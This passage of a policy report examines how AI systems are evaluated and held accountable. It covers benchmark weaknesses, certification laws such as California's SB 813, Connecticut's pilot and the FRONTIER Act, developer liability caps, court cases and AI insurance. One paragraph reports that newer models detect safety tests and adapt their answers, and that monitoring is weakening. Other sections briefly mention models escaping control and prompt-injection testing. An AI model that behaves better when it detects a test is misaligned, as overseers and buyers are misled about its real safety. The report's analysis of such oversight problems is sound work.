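These results are somewhat unfair to the models, which got only one attempt. A human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The gap may well be smaller now, but a buyer can't learn that from a benchmark that runs the same kind of automated tests.

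### Faults in other benchmarks

Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research center, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. More than half dated from 2023 or later. The researchers sorted the problems into nine groups. The problems included poor records of where the test data came from, contamination, gaming, and tests that don't measure the ability they are supposed to. The review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how many benchmarks are bad, because the researchers deliberately collected criticism.

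The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 395 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen checked whether each model's lead over the next one down was bigger than luck would easily explain. In 391 of the 394 pairs it wasn't, even without allowing for versions that developers tested privately. One of the three exceptions, the third-ranked model's lead over the fourth, stops being convincing if its developer privately tested three or more versions.

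With almost 400 models on one scale, models with adjacent ranks are bound to have close scores. The model in 10th place may still be clearly better than the one in 200th, so the count doesn't mean that the whole ranking is noise.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) instead criticize the authority given to AI tests. The US government defines a standard as an agreed technical procedure that experts develop and a recognized professional body typically approves. Companies that sell AI design many of the tests for it, yet companies and officials often talk about these tests as if they were standards. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this gives the companies' judgment a legitimacy it hasn't earned and shifts decisions away from experts in fields such as privacy and civil rights.

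SWE-bench Verified fits their description well. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks, reported its own scores on them, told everyone to move to another test and then withdrew that advice, all without needing a committee's approval. But the informal process was quick. OpenAI abandoned the faulty test after a year and a half, while FEMA often takes more than six years to replace a flood insurance map.

### Secret questions and real work

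One way to stop developers from studying a test is to keep its questions secret. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from private code that the company licensed from other businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. In September 2026 the best of eight combinations of model and supporting software, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Top scores on the public benchmarks are more than twice as high, but Real-SWE's tasks may be harder, so the difference doesn't measure contamination. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so a single one can change the result by up to ten points.

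Secret tasks are also harder to check. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were open to inspection, but a buyer cannot inspect Specific Labs' ten. OpenAI now favors tests that experts write from scratch. In its GDPval benchmark, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is slow and expensive.

Keeping questions secret also can't stop a model from detecting a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often do so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is in use. Monitoring models in use may not fully compensate, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring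 possible are weakening.

Buyers could learn more from the existing scores if developers explained how they got them. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared to beat OpenAI's GPT-6 on the coding scores published as of early September, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Developers had said very little about the instructions, tools and evaluation methods behind those scores, so two scores on the same benchmark could come from quite different procedures. On Specific Labs' ten private tasks that month, Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second. Ten tasks are too few to show which ranking is right, but the different result is a reason to distrust a ranking compiled from developers' announcements.

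Large differences in benchmark scores still reflect differences in useful ability. Epoch AI judged the setup of SWE-bench Verified realistic because a model gets the same code and problem report that a maintainer would see. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written fixes also approved more of them from newer, higher-scoring models, though approval may have risen more slowly than the scores. A buyer can reasonably expect a model that scores 80% to be a better programmer than one that scores 40%, but not to fix 80% of the buyer's own bugs or to beat a rival that scores 78%.

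## Laws that give AI certificates legal effect

A high benchmark score can win a company customers, but it seldom changes what the law requires of anyone, whereas a certificate could. The flood map matters to borrowers because Congress tied an insurance requirement to the map's flood-zone boundary. Lawmakers are starting to attach legal consequences to outside checks of AI too.

California considered making certified AI immune from lawsuits. Connecticut plans to let companies use certificates as evidence in court, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the law. A problem with all three American plans is that developers would usually choose and pay the organizations that judge them.

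### California's liability shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a California bill about occupational therapy, and a month later Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into a bill about AI (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft*, 2025). Under the bill, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would bring civil immunity for harms caused by the certified model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

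If the hospital's referral tool had held such a certificate and failed to flag an urgent letter, the patient could have lost the right to sue the company that made the tool. The patient would then have borne the cost of the harm, unless the hospital or an insurer paid.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a shield also weakens the incentive to be careful. He argues that a developer facing lawsuits has reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, while one with a shield has reason to do only what earns the shield. Suppose a $1 million safety measure would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the certifier doesn't ask for it. A developer that has to pay for the harm expects to save $4 million by adopting the measure, while an immune developer loses $1 million.

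Full immunity is a lot for the bill to offer developers when nobody has settled how to test these systems, though it had to offer them something because they could otherwise have skipped certification.

Lawmakers later rewrote the bill. *SB 813*, the California Legislature's analysis of the January 2026 version, describes a new state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations". A later California Assembly analysis describes two levels of standard. Registered auditors would check whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the independent verification organizations would check whether it went well beyond them. A buyer can learn more from two levels than from a single line like the one on a flood map.

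SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Weil was wrong to write in July 2026 that it had failed. Most California laws take effect the following January 1 unless they set another date, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The immunity comes from the 2025 version, and the bill changed so much afterwards that the final law may not contain it.

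### Connecticut's certificates as evidence

Connecticut offers companies a smaller reward. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (verifiers), and companies can volunteer their AI models for checking. The pilot replaces a similar one in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which would have run from July 2027 to June 2030.

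If a verified model injures someone or damages property and the victim sues, the company can show the court its certificate, but the court can still find the company liable. The certificate must cover the specific kind of harm in the case, and a company can't use it after behaving recklessly, misleading the verifier or failing to make a correction the verifier required. The certificate also gives no protection when the attorney general or a state agency takes the company to court.

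Verifiers may check for privacy harms as well as injuries and property damage, but courts may consider the certificates only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage. A privacy certificate might therefore reassure customers, but it would have no use in court.

Under the act, each applicant to become a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets. One could propose that a medical chatbot may miss 2% of emergencies, and another could propose 5%. The department can reject either target, but it would need to know what a reasonable one is to do so sensibly. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of law, is broadly right but understates the verifiers' power when it says that the state sets the safety goals and experts check whether products meet them.

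The certificate covers a model, and the act sets no fixed expiry date. Instead, verifiers must have procedures for checking a model again after a "material change", which includes a change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which it operates. This is a good rule, but it applies only to changes made by the company that took part in the program. A developer might get a certificate for its language model, and a vendor that never joined the program might later turn the model into a referral tool. If the tool harmed someone, the developer might show the court a certificate based on a quite different use. A judge could decide that the certificate doesn't cover the harm, but that would depend on how precisely the verifier had described its scope.

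The pilot may also be evaluated before there is much evidence about how well it works. The department must evaluate it by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after it starts. If approving the first verifiers takes six months and issuing the first certificates takes another three, that leaves six months of results. Few lawsuits would finish in that time. The evaluators could learn whether companies want certificates, but probably not whether certified models do less harm.

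Virginia has told a state commission to study verifiers, and Connecticut's evaluators must consider whether states should recognize each other's certificates. If states did, a company could get its certificate in the state with the least demanding verifier and use it in the others.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The federal plan, the FRONTIER Act, is compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

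The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it contains two separate checks:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Developer's AI spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
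| What the outsider asks | Does the company follow its own safety plan? | Are the plan and the company's safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

The compliance audit resembles the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the hospital example. A company can pass it with a poor safety plan if it follows the plan. The second check is harder because the verifier must decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

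Suppose a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The people who benefit may also not be those who would suffer the catastrophe.

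The verifier would look at the company's procedures and safeguards, including how it uses its models internally. It would consider only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident would also have to involve help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime by the AI itself, or a model escaping control. A referral tool that missed one urgent letter at each of 60 hospitals wouldn't count. A hospital could read the public version of a verifier's report and still not know whether its tool works.

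The bill handles outdated findings better than Connecticut's act does. If a verifier concludes that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, it must send the government and the developer a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who can order the developer to suspend the model.

Developers that broke the verification rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The maximum fine for one violation would hurt a company just above the revenue threshold, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but would be less than 1% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

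Even if the bill passed this month, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first available verifier.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

Most requirements in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to particular uses of AI. The Act treats hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

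These requirements are broad. A duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy doesn't specify how many urgent letters a vendor's referral tool may miss. European standards bodies are therefore writing detailed technical standards. Once the EU has cited one of these harmonised standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A provider may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough.

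The presumption doesn't depend on an outside certificate. For most high-risk uses that aren't part of an already regulated product, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess the system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption unless the EU has cited that standard for the purpose.

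The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under its proposal, they would apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

A business can become the provider without having built anything. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that takes a general-purpose chatbot and sets it to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still supply the necessary information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. (Separate EU rules decide who pays for defective products.)

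Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. It must explain what the model can and can't do and how to integrate it. Open-source models are exempt unless they are among the most powerful. The documentation should help the vendor of the referral tool more than a score on a medical exam would, but the vendor still has to find out how the finished tool performs on real letters.

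### Developers choosing their own referees

Mortgage finance has already had trouble with rating agencies paid by the companies whose securities they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those companies could choose their agency, and the agencies competed for their business. Weil argues that AI verifiers would be in the same position. A verifier that depends on a developer for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient verifier.

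Shopping around can produce bad certificates even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing with each of Connecticut's five verifiers, and their judgments are independent. If the developer tries all five, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The same problem arises when a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best score. Connecticut requires companies to take part in a way that is transparent to the public. That requirement would help a great deal if the department made companies disclose failed attempts.

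Supporters of verifiers answer that the government can revoke the license of one that is too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had not followed its advice. The government could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. These rules might even lead verifiers to recommend every correction they can think of to protect their licenses.

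Weil replies that a government able to second-guess the verifiers wouldn't need them much. This is a good objection but an overstated one, because checking a sample of a verifier's work takes fewer experts than doing all the work, and the government can learn something from accidents even if it can't predict them.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* doesn't answer Weil directly, but it accepts much of the problem. It reports that AI evaluators have no shared definition of independence and that many have business relationships with companies they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Fathom proposes copying financial auditing, with conflict-of-interest rules, professional qualifications and a separate body to accredit evaluators. Auditing shows that such a system can work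 when the client pays, but many of its rules came only after disasters such as the collapse of Enron, and AI evaluators don't yet have agreed standards to audit against. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but it has campaigned for these laws and so isn't a neutral judge of them.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, regulatory markets, partly with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Governments would license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy their services. Hadfield sees this as a way to bring private money and invention into regulation (*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, 2026).

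The same article also proposes a registry, which would partly meet Weil's objection about government expertise. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. Officials could use this information from every developer to learn what they need to know to supervise verifiers. Businesses that buy AI would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as a regulated lender may not make a loan on an uninsured house in the mapped flood zone. Registration wouldn't require a model to pass any test, so it wouldn't show buyers that the model is safe.

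### Testing paid for by insurers

Weil would rather require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. The precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to test and rate cars. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want accurate ratings. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down, and its safety mark now appears on billions of products.

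Manufacturers themselves now pay Underwriters Laboratories, which seems to undermine the argument. Weil explains that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they demand honest testing. AI can also harm people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and customers have less reason to pay to protect them.

An insurer has more to lose from a mistake than a verifier, which keeps its fee even if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover up to $500 million of harm, and the true chance of a claim that large is 1% a year. It would pay an average of $5 million a year for such claims, so if it estimated the chance at 0.2% and charged $1 million a year, it would lose an average of $4 million a year.

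Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have even less at stake than Weil's argument suggests. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in an AI cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. Some protection makes sense, because Fathom reports that the threat of unlimited liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. But with this much protection, a careless verifier would risk losing almost nothing except its license.

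Insurance works best for harms that are fairly likely and not too large. In the example, the insurer pays $500 million whether the damage is $500 million or $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Weil accepts this and would keep public oversight for the worst risks, and perhaps make all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes. The limitation matters because Weil wants to add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act, which is about catastrophes. A pandemic isn't insurable, though a $1 billion accident may be. Weil's best answer is that the same precautions, such as preventing the theft of models and monitoring what they do, reduce both insurable and uninsurable risks.

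AI insurers also have few past losses to study, unlike car insurers, who can learn from millions of crashes. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of either, and charged more where they were unsure. Developers would renew their policies every year, and the insurer would reassess the price when a developer had a major new model. The insurer's approval would cover the company's operations as a whole.

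Mortgage lending gives another reason to be cautious about compulsory AI insurance. Fannie Mae and the federal flood insurance program can both lose money when houses flood, yet government policy stops them from charging fully for the risk. If lawmakers required AI insurance and then capped premiums to keep it affordable, insurers would still pay for accidents, but developers could no longer judge from their premiums how dangerous their models were.

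## Contracts and insurance: who pays when a resold AI model fails

For now, when a resold AI model fails, contracts usually determine which business pays, and developers write theirs so that they pay very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap what a business customer can normally recover at a year's fees. Courts and the EU's new product liability rules can make developers and vendors pay injured people more than that, but they give much less protection to the hospital or company that used the tool. Insurance could cover some of the remaining loss, but many insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and compulsory insurance for AI developers is still only a proposal.

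### What developers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers get the model and its answers "as is", with no warranty that the answers are accurate or fit for any purpose. Customers must judge whether an answer suits their use and warn their own users to check factual claims. Anthropic won't pay for indirect losses such as lost profits or data. For other losses, it pays at most what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows. The cap also protects the customer, though a customer has fewer ways to harm Anthropic.

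The main exception is intellectual property. If someone claims that the model's training data or answers infringe a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, without a cap. This indemnity doesn't apply if the claim arises from the customer's own data or from combining the answers with other technology. The referral tool's vendor connects the model to patient records, so the vendor could lose some of this protection. Copyright is probably not the hospital's main worry, and Anthropic offers no similar indemnity for a missed letter.

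The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement was slightly more generous. OpenAI warranted that the service would match its documentation in all important respects, and the cap didn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. But customers had to cover claims against OpenAI related to applications they had built. If a patient sued OpenAI over the referral tool, the vendor would have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. The site's machine-written summary indicates that this version keeps the 12-month cap.

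OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that the company doesn't intend its products for diagnosing or treating illness. The same terms cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must verify its output and rely on their own professional judgment. A vendor might choose a model for medical use because of its score on medical exam questions, then find that the developer disclaims that use. OpenAI also makes users responsible for what its personal agents, called dots, do on their behalf, including purchases.

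Models with downloadable weights usually come with even less protection. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source license. The license provides no warranty and excludes liability for damages, unless the law requires otherwise or the developer has agreed otherwise in writing. It requires a vendor that offers its own customers a warranty to do so at its own risk and to protect the original developer from any resulting claims. These terms are reasonable for something the developer gives away, but they leave the vendor with no one to recover its losses from.

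These terms seem fairly typical. In March 2025 figures from TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center, summarized on stateofai.pages.dev, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% warranted that the product would match its documentation. Big customers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones, but a small vendor probably can't.

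### A $2 million loss

Suppose the hospital pays the vendor $60,000 a year for the referral tool, and the vendor caps its liability at a year's fees, as the developers do. The tool misses several urgent letters, and the hospital loses $2 million in settlements, legal costs and extra treatment. Under the cap, it can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. The hospital bears the other $1.94 million unless the law makes someone else pay or insurance covers it.

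The hospital may not even get the $60,000. The vendor could argue that settlements with patients are an indirect loss, or that it never promised any particular accuracy and so hasn't broken its contract.

The developer's share can be smaller still. Suppose ten hospitals use the tool, the vendor pays the developer $200,000 a year, and a faulty update to the model costs each hospital $2 million. If everyone recovers the maximum, the losses end up like this:

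| | Loss | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | $19.4m | 97% |
| Vendor | $0.4m | 2% |
| Developer | $0.2m | 1% |

The developer caused the fault and bears 1% of the loss. Like the share of credit risk that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep, this gives the developer a financial stake in quality, but its stake is very small.

The caps on liability still have a reasonable justification. A developer often can't see what a customer is using the model for, and it charges the same for summarizing a menu as for summarizing a cancer referral. If the hospital has a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million, its expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a vendor that accepted full liability would have to charge about $80,000 instead of $60,000. The hospital may therefore be getting a fair discount for bearing the risk itself, or it may be paying what it would have paid anyway, in which case the risk is unpriced.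 Nobody can tell which is true from the published terms, and a hospital can't easily work it out if it doesn't know how many letters the tool misses.

### Who the courts have held responsible

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Customers, patients and job applicants usually haven't, so they can sue for their whole loss if the law gives them a claim.

The deployer paid in the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air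 Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling shows that a company can't blame its chatbot, but the tribunal never considered a supplier or how the company should divide a loss with one. The case may not involve generative AI. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists the case as a hallucination, an answer that a model makes up.

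*Mobley v. Workday* is more important for vendors. Derek Mobley says that over 100 employers using Workday's screening software turned him down. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case go forward. She reasoned that if employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable as their agent, unlike a company that only sold them a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

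Neither decision found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it does. But if Mobley's theory succeeds, vendors whose tools make decisions will face claims from people with whom they have no contract. Such claims become stronger as the product takes over more of the decision, which is often its selling point.

Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than the year before. In one, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Google both built and deployed the feature, so no vendor shares the blame. The cases of 2026 include claims that AI systems have practiced law without a license and a growing number of wrongful death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each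 settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Many of these lawsuits will fail, but they show what kinds of claims insurers have to worry about.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, even if customers use it only over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

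If a defect in the referral tool injured a patient in Europe, the patient could sue the vendor as the manufacturer, and also the developer if the model was a defective component of the tool. Each could be liable for the full amount, and they would then have to divide it between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Merely using the tool doesn't make the hospital a manufacturer, though the patient may still have a negligence claim against it under national law.

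Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. The developer's liability cap would matter only if the vendor paid the patient and then tried to recover the money from the developer.

Patients would struggle to prove that a language model was defective, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the case is still too technically complex for the patient to prove, the court can presume a likely defect, or presume that the defect caused the harm when that is likely. Developers' internal test results could become important, because a company that knew its model did badly on realistic letters would have trouble defending it with an exam score.

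The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital couldn't use it to recover its own $1.94 million. The directive also wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or Mobley, whose complaint is discrimination. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a vendor that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

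### Policies that exclude AI and policies that cover it

Most insurance for AI failures comes from policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. If the referral tool misses a letter, the hospital might claim on its malpractice policy and the vendor on its policy for technology errors, and each insurer might argue that another policy should cover the loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was in such policies. They call this exposure unpriced because the insurers set their premiums without asking about AI.

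Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon and insurers such as QBE and Generali helped write the report. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI. The contributors know the market well, but several of their employers would profit if more companies bought AI insurance.

Insurers have started to remove the silent coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover businesses for injury or damage they cause to others. The wording defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, so the exclusion applies to a tool that drafts letters as well as an agent that moves money. W.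 R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

When a policy excludes a risk, the customer can at least see that it isn't covered, and the insurer doesn't cover a risk it never charged for. But the customer still has the risk, and the insurer no longer has a reason to measure it.

A smaller group of insurers covers AI expressly, through additions to existing policies or separate ones with limits of up to $50 million. These policies are expensive, hard to get and often narrow. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialize in different risks. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against model drift, where a model gets worse as the world changes.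 Armilla, which launched a policy backed by Lloyd's of London in 2025, focuses on hallucinations and broader AI liability, and Coalition focuses on deepfakes.

Leung and colleagues used insurers' public statements and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on coverage, because the policy may have conditions that the marketing leaves out. A vendor should therefore read "covers hallucinations" in an insurer's marketing with some caution.

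### What the AIUC-1 certificate tests

In 2025 AIUC, the lead author's company, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society, according to Zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, an interview with one of the company's founders and an auditor. The certificate is linked to insurance through Lloyd's of London.

A company that wants the certificate first works with AIUC to fix any gaps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC then attacks and tests the system for hallucinations, leaks of private data, unsafe use of software tools and harmful answers. It also tests for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the model in a document or web page. An outside firm does the final audit. One such firm, Schellman, says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits.

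The full audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter. A buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate, because the agent may have changed since the audit.

AIUC-1 is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 on the points it covers. A report by Trout and colleagues compares how the two standards handle hallucinations. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as checking answers against source documents, and requires an agent to pass outside tests. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires an organization to define and document its own checks. Three of that report's authors work for AIUC, which they disclose, but the difference is plain from the standards' published requirements. But an agent could pass all these tests and still be poor at spotting urgent letters, because general tests of safety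 and security don't measure how well a tool does one hospital's work. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the developer of the underlying model.

It is unclear whether a company with better test results pays a lower premium. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to use test scores in pricing, but they don't present this as AIUC's current practice. A pass-fail certificate for an agent has the same weakness as the line on a flood map, unless the insurer also looks at the scores behind it.

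The link to insurance gives AIUC a reason to test honestly, since bad testing should lead to more claims. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays and how much the insurers at Lloyd's pay. AIUC also writes the standard, helps companies meet it and runs the tests. An ordinary certifier with that many roles would have a serious conflict of interest. Bearing a share of the losses reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it.

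### How a premium could beat a benchmark

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer can't treat every mistake alike, as a benchmark score does. The same error by the same model may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank, so the premium has to depend on the customer, the task and what the agent has permission to do.

Trout and colleagues suggest a basic formula that multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. The insurer then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and adds a profit margin.

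Suppose the hospital receives 20,000 letters a year and the referral tool misses one urgent letter for every 1,000 it reads, or 20 a year. If one in 100 missed letters leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is 20 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $100,000 a year. An insurer that keeps 20% of the premium for expenses and profit would charge $125,000.

A rival tool costs $100,000 a year instead of $60,000 but misses half as many letters. Its insurance would cost $62,500.

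| | First tool | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Insurance | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Total | $185,000 | $162,500 |

The rival tool costs the hospital less once insurance is included. Even if both tools score 92% on the medical exam, the hospital could learn more from their premiums than from their scores. Unlike a benchmark's publisher, the insurer also loses money if it underestimates the miss rate.

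Xu and colleagues tested a detailed version of this idea. They scored each action an agent took by how hard it was to undo, how much it could affect and a few other features, then combined the score with what the customer stood to lose. On simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. Charging everyone the same made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms got a subsidy of up to $55,000. The uniform guarantee fee similarly makes inland borrowers subsidize coastal ones.

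Those dollar figures deserve little weight because Xu and colleagues set the rules that determined the losses their method then priced. Results on real agent behavior were weaker. On 5,000 recorded coding tasks, their risk score reached an AUC of 0.64, about the same as Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. A more complicated model they trained on the same records reached only 0.68. Even with a good pricing formula, an insurer will have trouble setting an accurate premium if it can barely tell dangerous runs from safe ones.

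Insurers can also reduce harm directly, and anesthesia is a good precedent. Starting in the 1980s, American malpractice insurers pooled their claims files so doctors could learn what was killing patients, and gave discounts of 15% to 25% to those who followed the resulting advice. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Operating rooms were also improving in other ways, but Trout and colleagues report that experts widely credit the project with a large part of the fall.

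Their evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. They report that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers consistently had much lower claims, relative to premiums, than the market as a whole, and they attribute this partly to better screening and advice. But they selected these insurers for their low claims, so the group was bound to do better than the market. In any year some insurers will have few claims by luck, and a wave of ransomware attacks will widen the gap between them and the rest. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers stayed at the top year after year.

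### Few claims and shared faults

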